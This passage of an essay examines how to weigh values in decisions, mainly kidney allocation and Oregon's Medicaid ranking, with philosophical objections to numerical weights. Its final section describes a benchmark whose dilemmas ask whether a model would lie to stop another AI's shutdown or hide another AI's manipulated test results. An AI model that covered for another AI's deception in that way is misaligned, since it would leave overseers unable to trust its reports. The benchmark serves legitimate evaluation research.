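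Ten of the 20 interviewees used a threshold or treated an attribute in some other non-linear way. Three considered whether a patient had any dependents, but not how many. One of them said that losing a parent causes enormous suffering whether there is one child or two. Others counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewer had told them that people on dialysis live for five to ten years on average.

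Participants also simplified the comparison between patients. Some ignored small differences, such as two years of waiting. Some chose between patients using the attribute they considered most important, and looked at others only if the patients were close on it. Others gave each patient a point for every attribute in that patient's favour. Two said that child dependents matter only if the children or the patient is young, so the importance of one attribute depended on another.

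Four people changed their opinions during the interview. One first said that working hours shouldn't matter, but later used them as a sign of post-transplant quality of life. Six said they were unsure about their judgements, and some said that more information could change their decision.

Yet when the interviewer described five ways of deciding, many participants said assigning weights was closest to what they did. They could say which attributes weighed more, but not exactly how much more. Keswani and colleagues add that many confused their own method with the one they would recommend as a policy, so some people may aspire to a weighted sum rather than use one.

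The study's three choices per person are too few to test whether these explanations are accurate. But Cousins and colleagues found similar patterns using choices alone. For one participant in an earlier kidney study, going from no dependents to one mattered far more than going from one to two, and life-years counted only when a patient had no dependents.

### Choices that no weights reproduce

Suppose a respondent counts dependents only as "none" or "some" and makes these two choices between patients who have waited equally long.

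| Patient chosen | Patient rejected |
|---|---|
| 10 life-years, 1 dependent | 15 life-years, no dependents |
| 15 life-years, 1 dependent | 10 life-years, 3 dependents |

The choice in the top row implies that one dependent is worth more than five years of life, while the choice in the bottom row implies that two extra dependents are worth less than five years. If every dependent counts the same, no weights can produce both choices. The analyst can change the scoring curve so that a patient with no dependents scores 0 and a patient with at least one scores 1. The usual weights of 0.5 for life-years, 0.3 for waiting and 0.2 for dependents then reproduce both choices.

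A "most important first" rule is harder for a weighted sum to imitate. Suppose someone always favours the patient who would gain more life and uses the other attributes only to break ties. If the survey gives life-years in whole numbers from 0 to 25, a weighted sum can copy this rule by giving life-years more than 25/26 (about 0.962) of the total weight, so that one extra year outweighs all the other attributes combined. If the survey uses months, the weight has to exceed 300/301. If differences can be as small as we like, no weight is large enough, because some gains in life will be too small to outweigh a long wait.

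Participants described a looser rule, in which they moved on to the next attribute when two patients were close on one attribute. Suppose "close" means within five years of life, and the next attribute is dependents.

| Patient | Life-years gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| F | 10 | 3 |
| G | 14 | 2 |
| H | 18 | 1 |

F and G are close in life-years, so F wins on dependents. G and H are close too, so G wins, also on dependents. But F and H are eight years apart, so H wins on life-years. To match these choices, a weighted sum would have to score F above G, G above H and H above F, which is impossible. The same is true of any method that gives each patient a single score, whatever scoring curves it uses. The consistency ratio wouldn't reveal the problem because it checks comparisons between attributes, not patients.

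A transplant service shouldn't simply copy this rule, because the order of the comparisons would determine who gets the kidney. If the service compares F with G first and then the winner with H, H gets the kidney. If it starts with G and H, F gets it, and if it starts with F and H, G gets it. The analyst should show the respondent all three patients together and ask who should come first.

Designers can also program a strict order of priority directly. Taheri, Bourgne and Ganascia (2023), in *Modelling Integration of Responsible AI Values for Ethical Decision Making*, rank recommendation systems this way on fairness, privacy and performance, partly because they think numerical scores can introduce arbitrary elements. A strict order avoids cycles, but it lets the slightest advantage in fairness outweigh any loss of privacy.

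### Priorities about the whole policy

Some priorities concern a pattern across decisions. For example, a person might want two regions to receive equal shares of the available kidneys, which can't be judged from a single allocation. Flanigan and Si model people who hold several priorities at once, some of them about such patterns, and call this internal pluralism.

Their model starts with decision rules, each of which specifies what to do in every possible case. A person ranks whole rules by each of their priorities, and each priority has a weight. To choose whether patient A or B gets a kidney, the person imagines what a rule does in all other cases, then asks how much better the rule would be, according to one priority, if it gave the kidney to A instead of B. The answer may depend on the rule's choices in those other cases, so the person repeats this for every possible set of those choices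 and combines the results, for example by averaging.

The person then multiplies each priority's result by its weight and adds up the support for each patient separately. Call the totals s(A) and s(B). If s(A) + s(B) is below some threshold, nothing important is at stake and the person is indifferent. If the total is large enough but

|s(A) − s(B)| < τ × (s(A) + s(B))

the person is conflicted, where τ is the share of the total by which one side must lead. Otherwise, the person has a clear preference.

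With the usual weights, A's ten extra years of life provide 0.2 of support, and B's six extra years of waiting provide 0.3. B leads by 0.1, which is a fifth of the total support. If the person needs a lead of at least a quarter of the total, the choice between A and B is a conflict. A patient who has waited two years longer than A and is otherwise identical also leads A by 0.1, but the total support is only 0.1, so someone who needs a total of at least 0.25 is indifferent. A weighted sum gives the same lead in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish conflict from indifference.

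If both thresholds are zero and every priority can be judged one case at a time, the model reduces to the standard ones, including Bradley-Terry. Flanigan and Si prove that pairwise choices can completely fail to reveal a priority that can't be judged one case at a time. Suppose a service has two kidneys, each of which can go to the north or the south, and a person wants each region to get one. One kidney should go south if the other goes north, and north if the other goes south. These two possibilities cancel out, so the priority doesn't affect the person's answers. However many pairs the analyst collects, the answers are consistent with any weight on equal shares from zero to just below one.

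The resulting policy can be very bad by the person's own standards. In an example adapted from theirs, a person gives equal shares a weight of 0.9 and favouring the north a weight of 0.1. Only the preference for the north affects the person's answers, so a policy based on a standard analysis sends both kidneys north. By the person's own weights, that policy scores 0.1 out of 1, while an equal split scores 0.95.

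A preference for a slightly uneven split can also mislead an analyst. Someone who wants 55 per cent of kidneys to go north would rather send two kidneys north than two south. When asked about one of them without knowing where the other will go, they pick the north every time. The analyst then concludes that the north should get every kidney.

The proof assumes that people consider every possible background equally, so questions that describe recent allocations or compare whole policies could still reveal such priorities. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to describe their priorities in words, then using those descriptions to interpret their choices. They haven't yet tested this on real respondents.

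### Letting people say that they are undecided

Most surveys make people choose even when they feel conflicted or indifferent. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) gave two groups 15 choices about kidney allocation and let only one group answer "flip a coin" instead of choosing.

| | Chose the more popular patient | Chose the other patient | Flipped a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
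| 60 people who had to choose | 751 | 149 | – |
| 62 people who could flip a coin | 581 | 74 | 275 |

People who could flip a coin instead of choosing did so for 30 per cent of answers. In the group that had to choose, 83 per cent of answers went to the more popular patient. In the group with the coin, that figure is 89 per cent if the flips are discarded and 77 per cent if each flip counts as half a vote for each patient, so neither method reproduces the forced-choice result. If the groups were otherwise alike, about 71 per cent of the coin flips would have gone to the more popular patient under a forced choice. Many people who choose the coin therefore seem to have a preference they would rather not act on.

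Forced choices can also make a trivial difference look important. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. People overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker when they had to choose, but most flipped a coin when that was an option. A model fitted to the forced answers would probably exaggerate how much people want drinking to count.

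A second survey examined why people were undecided. Among 106 people who used the coin at least once, some were best described by a model in which they flipped it when the patients were nearly equal, and others by a model in which they flipped it when both patients had strong claims. Nobody was best described by a model in which people decide only if one patient is better on every attribute, so people evidently can resolve many conflicts between attributes.

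Flanigan and Si used simulations to estimate how much forced answers distort the weights. Their simulated people weighed five attributes and, when undecided, tossed a coin, followed their most important attribute or favoured the patient most like themselves. The learning program was built on the assumption that they were following the standard model.

| How undecided people answered | Average loss from the learned policy | Loss in the worst case |
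|---|---|---|
| Tossed a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed the most important attribute | 1.1% | 17% |
| Favoured the patient most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The losses are shares of the difference in value between the best and worst available choices. The errors in the weights reached 14 to 24 per cent of the maximum possible error. So forced answers may be good enough for most allocations but lead to serious mistakes in a few.

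The program also learned the weights faster when the simulated people could report indecision. With moderate indecision, the total error in the five weights fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions. After 100 questions it was 0.014, compared with 0.16 for forced answers that followed the standard model perfectly and 0.34 when the program discarded undecided answers. Asking people whether they were conflicted or indifferent, instead of just offering an "undecided" option, added almost nothing.

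Real surveys will probably gain less, because the simulated people never made a mistake about being indifferent, which made those reports unusually informative. Flanigan and Si also warn that real people might choose "undecided" to save effort. Still, indecision seems common enough to record. When Flanigan and Si reanalysed the 20 kidney interviews, they found signs of it, such as hedging or going back and forth, in 18. The original study counted only six people as uncertain. The new count is higher partly because it included milder signs.

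A survey should therefore offer an "undecided" option and ask people who choose it why they did. "Flip a coin" is a poor label for this option because some people may choose it to mean that a lottery is the fairest way to allocate the kidney. They have made a decision, and a policy could carry it out. Designers also can't rely on language models to reproduce human hesitation. *Who Gets the Kidney?* reports that the models tested rarely chose to flip a coin, and that rewording the option made little difference.

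### Values that people refuse to trade

Some people refuse to trade certain values for any amount of something else, and no finite weight can represent that refusal. In *Protected Values* (1997), Baron and Spranca define protected values as those that people resist trading for anything else, especially money. They suggest that these values are absolute rules about actions, so the amount of harm matters less than usual. For example, someone might consider it just as wrong to destroy a small ancient forest as a large one. Philip Tetlock and colleagues found in 2000 that merely proposing to exchange a sacred value for money provoked moral outrage.

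These refusals are less absolute than they sound. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, asked 50 students about 13 actions, including removing dying patients' organs without their consent. No benefit could ever justify that action, according to 64 per cent of the students. Across all 13 actions, the figure was 57 per cent. When the interviewer asked the students to think of benefits that would make each action acceptable, they did so for 53 per cent of their refusals but withdrew only about 10 per cent of the refusals.

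In later experiments, people were less likely to call a value absolute when the harm was smaller or less probable. They were also willing to choose between two protected values, though they tended to think such conflicts don't happen in reality. Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are open to challenge. The results for small and unlikely harms support this conclusion better than the counterexamples do, because most people who thought of a counterexample kept their original answer. They may have considered it too far-fetched to affect a policy.

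Studies also disagree on whether protected values are mainly prohibitions. Ritov and Baron (1999), in *Protected Values and Omission Bias*, found that people with protected values were especially opposed to causing harm by acting, compared with letting it happen. But Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, linked protected values more often to a duty to act. They also found that people with strong protected values gave the same answers however the options were framed, while those with few did not. A refusal to trade may therefore be one of the steadier things a respondent reports. But the indifference to quantity may depend on how people are asked, because *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?* replicated it with one method but not another.

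An analyst should usually treat a protected value as a constraint, which removes forbidden options before the weighted sum ranks the rest. If the value is given an enormous weight instead, a negligible risk of a breach could outweigh every other consideration. But a constraint also needs limits. If a rule forbids taking organs without consent, a transplant service still has to decide whether a one-in-a-million chance of an error in the consent records rules out a transplant. The analyst should ask respondents about such risks, and about what to do when two constraints together rule out every option.

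### Predicting choices without describing the reasoning

The main defence of weighted sums is that they don't have to describe how people think. In 1960 the psychologist Paul Hoffman argued that such a model can predict a person's judgements without reproducing the process behind them. Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that even crude weights, such as equal ones, can predict outcomes well if each attribute counts in the right direction. Predictions in some of Dawes's examples could be checked against students' later grades, but no later event shows who should have received a kidney.

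Weighted sums predict kidney choices well. Cousins and colleagues analysed two sets of real choices. In one, a standard logistic model predicted 89 per cent of new choices correctly and their own more flexible model predicted 90 per cent. In the other, both predicted 90 per cent. But models with similar accuracy can imply different rules. One simulated decision-maker gave a patient one point for gaining more life than the other patient, one for having any dependents and one for waiting more than six years. The logistic model predicted 74 per cent of this decision-maker's noisy choices and the flexible model 76 per cent, but only the flexible model clearly showed the jump at six years.

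The flexible model learns a separate scoring curve for each attribute and can let one attribute change the curve for another. It can represent someone who cares whether a patient has dependents but not how many, or who considers dependents only when the patient is young. It can't reproduce the cycle between F, G and H, because it still gives each patient a score. Adding interactions takes more data, since eight attributes form 28 pairs that might interact.

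Cousins and colleagues think that accurate prediction may be enough for an online recommender system, but that moral decisions require a model of the decision process. This requirement is too strict for some limited uses. A weighted sum is probably adequate for breaking ties between patients like those in the survey, if it has predicted new choices in difficult cases and the people affected don't need the reasoning explained.

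How respondents reach their answers matters more when the policy will be applied to unfamiliar cases. Suppose a respondent treats having any dependents as worth five years of life, but no patient in the survey has more than one. A weighted sum fits every answer, but it will later give a patient with three dependents an advantage worth ten years of life over a patient with one.

Knowing the rule also matters when someone has to justify the decision. A patient who is denied a kidney because of a rule about dependents should be able to learn what the rule is, and the people who supplied the weights should be able to recognise it as theirs. Even a model that is right 99 per cent of the time could violate a protected value in the remaining cases.

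An analyst can test for these problems by adding a few cases to the survey: a patient with one dependent against a patient with three, a trio like F, G and H, and an option that breaks a rule the respondent has called absolute. If the respondent's answers depart from the weighted sum, the analyst should ask whether the service should follow the rule behind those answers, since some people will see that rule as just a shortcut for getting through the questions.

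## The philosophical objection to numerical weights

Someone who decides by adding up weighted attributes could still be making a mistake. Interviews and surveys can show how people reason about kidneys, but several philosophers argue that moral considerations themselves don't combine the way a weighted sum requires. They object to different parts of the formula, so a reply to one objection may not answer another.

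### Options that are neither better, worse nor equal

A weighted sum gives every option a number, so for any two options, either one scores higher or they tie. The small-improvement argument is meant to show that one option can be neither better than another, nor worse, nor equally good. Joseph Raz used it in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), and Ruth Chang developed it in "The Possibility of Parity" (2002).

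Take patient A, who would gain 20 years of life and has waited one year, and patient B, who would gain ten and has waited seven. Suppose someone thinks hard about them and concludes that neither has the stronger claim to the kidney. A new test then shows that A would gain an extra month. The argument has four premises:

1. A's claim is not stronger than B's, and B's is not stronger than A's.
2. A's claim with the extra month is stronger than A's claim without it.
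3. A's claim with the extra month is still not stronger than B's.
4. If A and B had exactly equal claims, any claim stronger than A's would be stronger than B's.

The last three premises imply that the two claims were never equal, and the first premise rules out either being stronger, so no pair of scores can represent their relation.

Raz concluded that reason doesn't settle such choices. Chang thinks the options can still be comparable, and uses artists to argue for this. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, but they weren't equally creative either, because a slightly more creative Mozart would still not have surpassed Michelangelo. Mozart was clearly more creative, however, than a very bad artist, whom Chang calls Talentlessi. If Talentlessi improved in tiny steps until he matched Michelangelo, it would be strange for one step to turn him from an artist we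 can compare with Mozart into one we can't. Chang therefore concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, and describes them as "on a par".

John Broome's "Is Incommensurability Vagueness?" (1997) probably gives the best reply. "Stronger claim" may be vague, as "bald" is, so that it is neither true nor false that A's claim is stronger than B's. People who accept the first and third premises would then be mistaking the lack of a definite answer for a definite "no".

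Numbers can represent vagueness if the analyst uses a range of weights. Suppose a person accepts any ratio from 2 to 3 between the weight on life-years and the weight on waiting. A ranks above B only if the ratio is more than 2.5, so the person's values don't settle the choice. If A would gain 21 years, the required ratio falls to about 2.27, which is still within the person's range. If A would gain more than 22.5 years, A ranks above B at every ratio the person accepts.

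A range of weights also suits parity. Wlodek Rabinowicz's "Value Relations" (2008) treats two things as on a par when it is permissible to prefer either one. The dispute between Chang and Broome therefore matters little to an analyst, who has reason to reject a single exact set of weights either way. A respondent's indecision doesn't prove either of them right, because the respondent may not know which claim is stronger.

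### Reasons that change with the context

Experiments show that context changes the weights people give to values. Jonathan Dancy argues in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) that context often should change them. According to his holism, a consideration that favours an action in one case may have no force in another, or may count against the action.

In one of Dancy's examples, you have borrowed a book from someone, which is normally a reason to return it to that person. If you learn that the person stole it from a library, this reason disappears rather than being outweighed by the library's claim. Reasons for belief work the same way. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to think it is red, but if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, it is a reason to think it is blue. If moral reasons work like other reasons, none of them has a fixed weight across cases.

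In the kidney example, a year of waiting normally strengthens a patient's claim. But if a clerk entered the wrong date, the extra years on the record don't strengthen it. If a patient spent several years turning down suitable kidneys in the hope of a perfect one, some people would say those years weaken the claim. An exchange rate of 0.05 per year of waiting would wrongly strengthen both patients' claims.

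A defender of fixed weights can reply that these examples describe the reason incompletely. On this view, the full reason is having borrowed the book from someone entitled to lend it, or having waited for years without a suitable offer, and these may count equally everywhere. Dancy doubts that anyone could complete such a description, since some further circumstance might always change how the reason counts. But Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge point out in *Principled Ethics* (2006) that holism is compatible with rules, because a rule can include the conditions under which a consideration counts. For example, a rule could value a year of waiting at 0.05 unless the patient declined a suitable kidney that year.

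The holist objection to numerical weights is therefore strongest when nobody can foresee the exceptions. A transplant service makes one kind of decision from a limited set of records, so it can write the known exceptions into its formula and let doctors report new ones. The designer of a general-purpose AI assistant has no comparable list of exceptions to start from.

### The additive fallacy

Even if each consideration had a known weight in a given case, it wouldn't follow that the weights can be added together. Kagan (1988) makes this objection in *The additive fallacy* while discussing contrast arguments, which compare two cases that differ in only one factor to find out whether that factor matters.

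James Rachels gave a contrast argument in 1975. One man drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance. Another man plans to do the same, finds that his cousin has slipped and hit his head, and watches him drown. The two men seem equally bad, so Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die.

Kagan objects that this conclusion depends on the assumption that a factor that makes a difference in one case makes a difference in every case. That would be true if the moral status of an act were the sum of separate contributions from each factor, but it could be false if the factors interact. Self-defence is a plausible example of such an interaction. Killing a person usually seems much worse than failing to save one, but if someone is trying to murder you, it seems just as permissible to push them into a pit as to let them fall into it. If so, the size of the moral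 difference between killing and letting die varies between cases, and no single number can represent it in a sum.

Doubts about adding are older than Kagan's paper. *The Significance of Value Additivity* calls value additive if the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts, and cites G. E. Moore's 1903 warning that this is false of some wholes, which he called "organic unities". For example, a football team of mediocre players who coordinate well may beat a team of brilliant individualists.

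The kidney score has the same problem, because a patient who would gain no life at all can outrank A. One alternative is to multiply the life-years score by the rest:

score = v(life) × (0.5 + 0.3 × v(waiting) + 0.2 × v(dependents))

The patient who would gain nothing now scores 0, but A also overtakes B, by 0.453 to 0.347, with the same three weights. So the choice between adding and multiplying can matter as much as the weights, and few surveys ask people about it.

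The best reply is that when attributes interact, the list contains the wrong ones. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends the view that a thing's total goodness is the sum of the goodness of its features, starting from those people value for their own sake. A football coach values individual brilliance as a means of winning, so brilliance shouldn't have its own weight. Waiting might likewise matter only as a sign of hardship. This reply is less convincing for self-defence, where it is hard to say which more basic feature would make the values add up again.

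A mathematical reply is that logarithms turn products into sums, since log(xy) = log x + log y. When all the factors are positive, a sum with different scoring curves can therefore reproduce the ranking that a product gives. Neither reply justifies taking attributes directly from a survey, scoring them linearly and adding up the results.

### Reasons that exclude other reasons

In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), Raz argues that some reasons prevail over others by removing them from consideration. He calls a reason not to act on certain other reasons an exclusionary reason. The idea of weighing, by contrast, suggests that the reason that prevails must have been the heavier one.

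In one of Raz's examples, Colin promises his wife that he will base decisions about their son's education only on the son's interests. He then considers an expensive school whose fees would stop him from leaving his job to write a book. The book is a reason against the school, perhaps a strong one, but the promise means that Colin shouldn't weigh it at all. Similarly, a member of a transplant committee may have a friend on the waiting list. Giving friendship a weight of zero leads to the right decision but misdescribes the reason for it, because the friendship still matters to the member.

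In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls gives another kind of priority. He puts principles of justice in lexical order, which means that the second principle applies only once a society has satisfied the first. Basic liberties come first, so a society that can secure them may not trade freedom of conscience for higher incomes, however much higher. Many people think of rights in a similar way. A surgeon may not take an unwilling person's kidneys to save two patients, and it would be odd to explain this by saying that consent has a greater weight than two lives.

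The best reply is that hardly anyone thinks such priorities hold without limit. Rawls accepted that a lexical order is unlikely to be strictly correct in general, and defended it as a useful approximation under certain conditions. Most people who believe in rights would also permit violating one to prevent a large enough catastrophe, and specifying how large it must be means stating a trade-off.

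Below that limit, a designer can apply the priority before calculating any scores, as with protected values. *Operationalizing Pluralist AI Governance with the Integrated Axiology–MCDA Framework* (2026) does this for choices between AI systems. Before weighing the options, it excludes or reconsiders any that fall below minimum standards for values such as dignity and autonomy. This answers most of the objection, though people may still have to weigh considerations to decide whether an option meets the standard.

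### The case for weighing

Defenders of weighing often keep the idea that reasons have weights but give up the simple formula for combining them. In *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013), Broome describes a reason as something that counts for or against an action in an explanation of what a person ought to do. The weights in such an explanation need not be exact numbers or combine by simple addition. Errol Lord and Barry Maguire, in their introduction to the 2016 collection *Weighing Reasons*, find additivity, "or something like it", attractive because it is intuitive and workable.

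Other work on the weight of reasons gives each reason two weights. Joshua Gert distinguishes a reason's power to justify an action from its power to require one. Saving a stranger's life justifies giving them one of your kidneys, but most people think it doesn't require you to. A single weight can't capture this. If the stranger's life outweighs the cost to you, refusing is wrong, and if the cost outweighs the life, donating is a mistake. With two weights, saving the stranger's life can justify the sacrifice without requiring it. The distinction matters less to a transplant service because it has to give each donated kidney to someone.

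Defenders of numerical weights can also adjust each weight to the context before adding them up. Waiting time, for example, might get zero weight for the years in which a patient declined suitable kidneys. This concedes a lot to Dancy and Kagan, but a transplant service could still carry out the calculation.

A more practical defence is that a committee that refuses to use numbers still has to choose between A and B. If it gives the kidney to A, it acts as though life-years had more than 2.5 times the weight of waiting, assuming every year counts the same. This is a good reply to people who think they can avoid responsibility for a trade-off by refusing to state a weight. But it doesn't show that the committee has weights, because its next decision might imply a ratio below 2.5.

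Published weights also give people something definite to challenge. In *Decisional value scores*, Waters, Mapp and Honenberger (2024) list reduced ambiguity and clearer standards among the benefits of ethical metrics. They also warn that people may never agree on what the underlying concepts mean, and that many metrics are only proxies for the values that matter. Publishing weights therefore helps only if people use them to find mistakes, as they did in Oregon when the state tried to rank medical treatments by formula in 1990.

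### How Oregon ranked treatments

In 1987 Oregon decided that Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, would no longer pay for most organ transplants. It then refused to pay for a bone-marrow transplant for a boy with leukaemia, which caused a public outcry. The state wanted a more defensible way to decide what to cover, so in 1989 it set up a Health Services Commission to rank treatments by importance. The aim was for Medicaid to cover more people by paying for fewer services.

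The commission began with a telephone survey of 1,001 Oregonians, who rated symptoms and limitations from 0 (as bad as death) to 100 (good health). *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences*, part of a 1992 evaluation by the federal Office of Technology Assessment, describes how the ratings became weights. Each problem had a negative weight, and a person's health score was 1 plus the weights of up to four problems.

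Clinicians then estimated how likely each outcome was with and without treatment. Baker (1999), in *Cost-Effectiveness Articles*, sets out the rest of the calculation. The commission multiplied the probability of each outcome by its health score and added up the results to get an expected score with treatment, Q₁, and without it, Q₀. The treatment's rank depended on

cost of treatment / ((Q₁ − Q₀) × years the benefit lasts)

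which is the cost of one quality-adjusted year of life. The list covered about 1,600 services, with the cheapest per year at the top. Removing an inflamed appendix came out at $122.

David Hadorn's 1991 article "Setting Health Care Priorities in Oregon" gives the figures behind one of the most criticised results.

| Treatment | Gain in health score | Years | Cost | Cost per quality-adjusted year |
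|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capping a tooth | 0.08 | 4 | $38 | About $120 |
| Removing an inflamed appendix | 0.97 | 48 | $5,744 | About $120 |

The state could cap about 150 teeth for the price of one appendix operation. The formula valued those caps at about 48 quality-adjusted life years, slightly more than the 47 for the operation, which would save the patient's life.

DiPrete and Coffman recall in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* that the list conflicted substantially with the judgement of every commissioner. It ranked cheap, effective treatments for minor problems, such as teeth displaced by thumb-sucking, above moderately expensive, moderately effective treatments for very serious conditions. The commission dropped the formula and ranked 17 broad categories instead. Treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery came first, maternity care second, and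 treatments that make little or no difference last. The commissioners sorted services within each category by effectiveness and cost, then moved some by hand.

### Were the inputs or the formula at fault?

The inputs were poor. *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Meyer and colleagues, 1996) compared the state's lists with published cost-effectiveness estimates. The correlation was −0.08 for the 1990 list and 0.39 for the 1991 list, which the commission produced after abandoning the formula. If the published estimates were roughly right, the 1990 list failed even to rank treatments by cost-effectiveness.

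Inconsistent survey answers were probably not the main problem. Although 38 per cent of respondents gave at least one logically inconsistent answer, the federal evaluators found that correcting for this would have moved only 49 services, or 7 per cent, by ten or more places on a later list. None would have crossed the line between funded and unfunded.

One faulty input came from the assumption that the effects of health problems add up. In Oregon's survey, losing consciousness from seizures, blackouts or coma had a weight of only −0.114, while stomach aches, vomiting or diarrhoea had −0.370. The earlier Californian survey on which Oregon had based its own gave −0.407 and −0.290 respectively. The federal evaluators trace the difference to how Oregon asked the question. Respondents considered loss of consciousness only in someone who was already in a hospital or nursing home, confined to a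 bed or wheelchair, and in need of help to eat or use the toilet. Such a person had little health left to lose, so losing consciousness made only a small further difference. The commission then used the same small weight for people who were otherwise well.

This is the mistake Kagan describes. A better survey could not have fixed it while the commission kept adding weights together, because no single weight works for both an otherwise healthy person with seizures and the bedridden patient. The Californian weight is more plausible for the healthier person, but together with Oregon's other weights, it would give the bedridden patient a score of −0.12, which is worse than death.

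The formula also left out a value the commissioners cared about, the rule of rescue, which is the special duty people feel to save a life in immediate danger. Hadorn argued that because of this duty, even perfect data would have produced an unacceptable list. *Cost Containment in Oregon*, a letter to a medical journal, reports that the physician David Eddy blamed both errors in the data and omitted values such as this one.

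Others replied that the formula could reflect the rule of rescue if it used different inputs. Baron and Ubel (2001), in *Revising a priority list based on cost-effectiveness*, give the example of a person who rates a condition as halfway between death (0) and normal health (1), but would rather save 25 lives than cure 100 people of it. The rating implies that the 100 cures are worth 50 lives, but the person's choice implies that they are worth no more than 25, so the condition should score at least 0.75 instead of 0.5. If the commission had asked people to make such choices, minor conditions might have ranked lower without any change to the formula.

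People's dislike of a list also doesn't prove that it is wrong. Baron and Ubel had 70 people rate 16 treatments, taking costs into account, and showed each person a list based on their own ratings. Even so, 47 wanted to change it. They tended to move expensive and highly beneficial treatments up, though the correlations were only about 0.1. Baron and Ubel think that people pay less attention to cost when they look at a finished list. The commissioners may have made the same mistake about appendix operations, although this seems unlikely to explain all of their objections.

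The inputs were therefore bad enough to discredit the 1990 list by themselves, so its failure can't show that numbers are unsuitable for setting priorities. But the formula also contributed to the failure, because it added up problems that interact and ignored how serious a condition was initially.

Oregon's later attempts are better evidence about the form. In 1992 the federal government rejected a revised plan, and HHS's *Medicaid* (1992) gives discrimination against disabled people as the main reason. DiPrete and Coffman explain that the survey results might have reflected prejudice about life with a disability, so the commission had to remove them. In Raz's terms, the law excluded those opinions, however strongly people held them.

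The commission then sorted treatments by whether they prevented death and by cost. This simple order did badly. According to the Health Services Commission's *2006 Biennial Review of the Prioritized List*, the commissioners had to adjust about 75 per cent of the entries by hand. In 2006 they went back to weights, but with a different formula:

score = category weight × sum of impacts × effectiveness × need for treatment

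The impacts include lost years of healthy life, suffering and effects on other people. Treatment for schizophrenia scores 75 × 16 × 3 × 1 = 3,600, while treatment for a mild sprain scores 5 × 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 2. The National Academies' *Priority Setting and Value-Based Insurance Design* explains that effectiveness multiplies the other factors so that a useless treatment scores zero, however serious the condition. The commissioners rejected a strict order of categories because some services in the second category were at least as important as some in the first.

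This time they adjusted fewer than 5 per cent of the entries by hand. The low figure shows that a formula with weights can fit considered judgements much better than a cruder rule. It doesn't prove that the order was right, because part of the improvement came from choosing category weights that gave the order they wanted. The ranking is now ending for a legal reason. Oregon Health Authority (2026) says the federal waiver for the list expires by 1 January 2027, after which the state can't use a treatment's rank to refuse coverage.

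### What critics of preference-based alignment conclude

Some AI researchers have drawn on these arguments. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise the practice of treating people's values as preferences, representing those preferences as a utility function, and building AI systems to satisfy them. A utility function ranks every pair of options, so it leaves no room for values that have no common scale. It also loses the meaning of concepts such as kindness, because it records which option a person prefers but not why. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that a rational agent need not have a complete ranking.

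"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, rather than human preferences, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. Such standards can work as exclusionary reasons, meaning reasons to leave certain considerations out of a decision. For example, a medical assistant that keeps records confidential doesn't weigh a neighbour's curiosity against the patient's privacy.

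This argument works better against taking weights directly from people's choices than against using weights at all. A kidney score that patients, doctors and the public had debated and accepted could be the kind of standard Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want. Negotiated standards can also conflict, and then someone has to decide how much of one to give up for another.

### Which numbers the arguments rule out

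Only incommensurability could count against all numerical weights. If Raz is right that there is sometimes no truth about which of two patients' claims is stronger, no formula can correctly rank those patients. A range of weights could still identify them as a pair that needs another method, such as a lottery. If the claims are on a par or the comparison is vague, the objection applies only to exact weights.

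Holism is an objection to fixed weights, but it rules out setting them in advance only where nobody can list the exceptions. Kagan's argument is an objection to adding considerations together, and it doesn't rule out other formulas, such as the multiplication Oregon used. The argument from priority shows that some considerations don't belong in the calculation, but it is not an objection to weighing the rest.

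A transplant service could therefore keep a numerical score without treating the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 as exact and permanent values. It would need to settle who is eligible before scoring anyone, give no points for waiting or dependents to a patient the kidney wouldn't help, state when a year of waiting doesn't count, and say what happens when reasonable weights favour different patients.

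## Testing whether language models act on the values they rank highest

A transplant service that used a language model to help score patients would need to know how the model weighs one consideration against another. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that organisations that buy a commercial model take on priorities set by the vendor, which they can neither see nor renegotiate. In Park's experiments, training Meta's Llama to be safe and helpful also changed how it ranked the stakeholders in business decisions.

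The easiest way to find out a language model's priorities is to ask it, but this gives only a stated ranking, which needs to be checked against the model's choices just as a person's ranking does. The check is in some ways easier with a model, because a researcher can give it thousands of dilemmas, start a new conversation each time so that earlier answers have no influence, and even train the model to use weights the researcher has picked.

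### Working out a ranking from dilemmas

*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called LitmusValues. Its 16 classes of value, such as truthfulness, privacy, care and creativity, come from the principles that Anthropic and OpenAI publish for their models.

The cases come from a companion dataset, AIRiskDilemmas. The team started with 1,040 simple questions, such as whether the model would lie about another AI's intentions to keep that AI from being shut off. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, turned each question into ten detailed dilemmas, and the team sampled 3,000 of them. In one, an AI developing new treatments has been manipulating its test results, but shutting it down would halt trials that are helping terminally ill patients. The model under test has to decide whether to hide the deception in its report.

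Claude 3.5 Sonnet also listed the values that support each action and put each value into one of the 16 classes. Reporting the deception might count as truthfulness, and hiding it as protection. Human annotators checked 150 dilemmas and rated how well the values matched the actions, giving an average of 4.25 out of 5. They judged only the listed values, so their ratings can't show whether the list missed a value that influenced the choice.

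Each choice then counts as a win for the values behind the chosen action over the values behind the rejected one. Chiu and colleagues turn the wins into Elo ratings, which come from chess. On the usual scale, if two values have ratings R₁ and R₂, the predicted chance that the first one wins is

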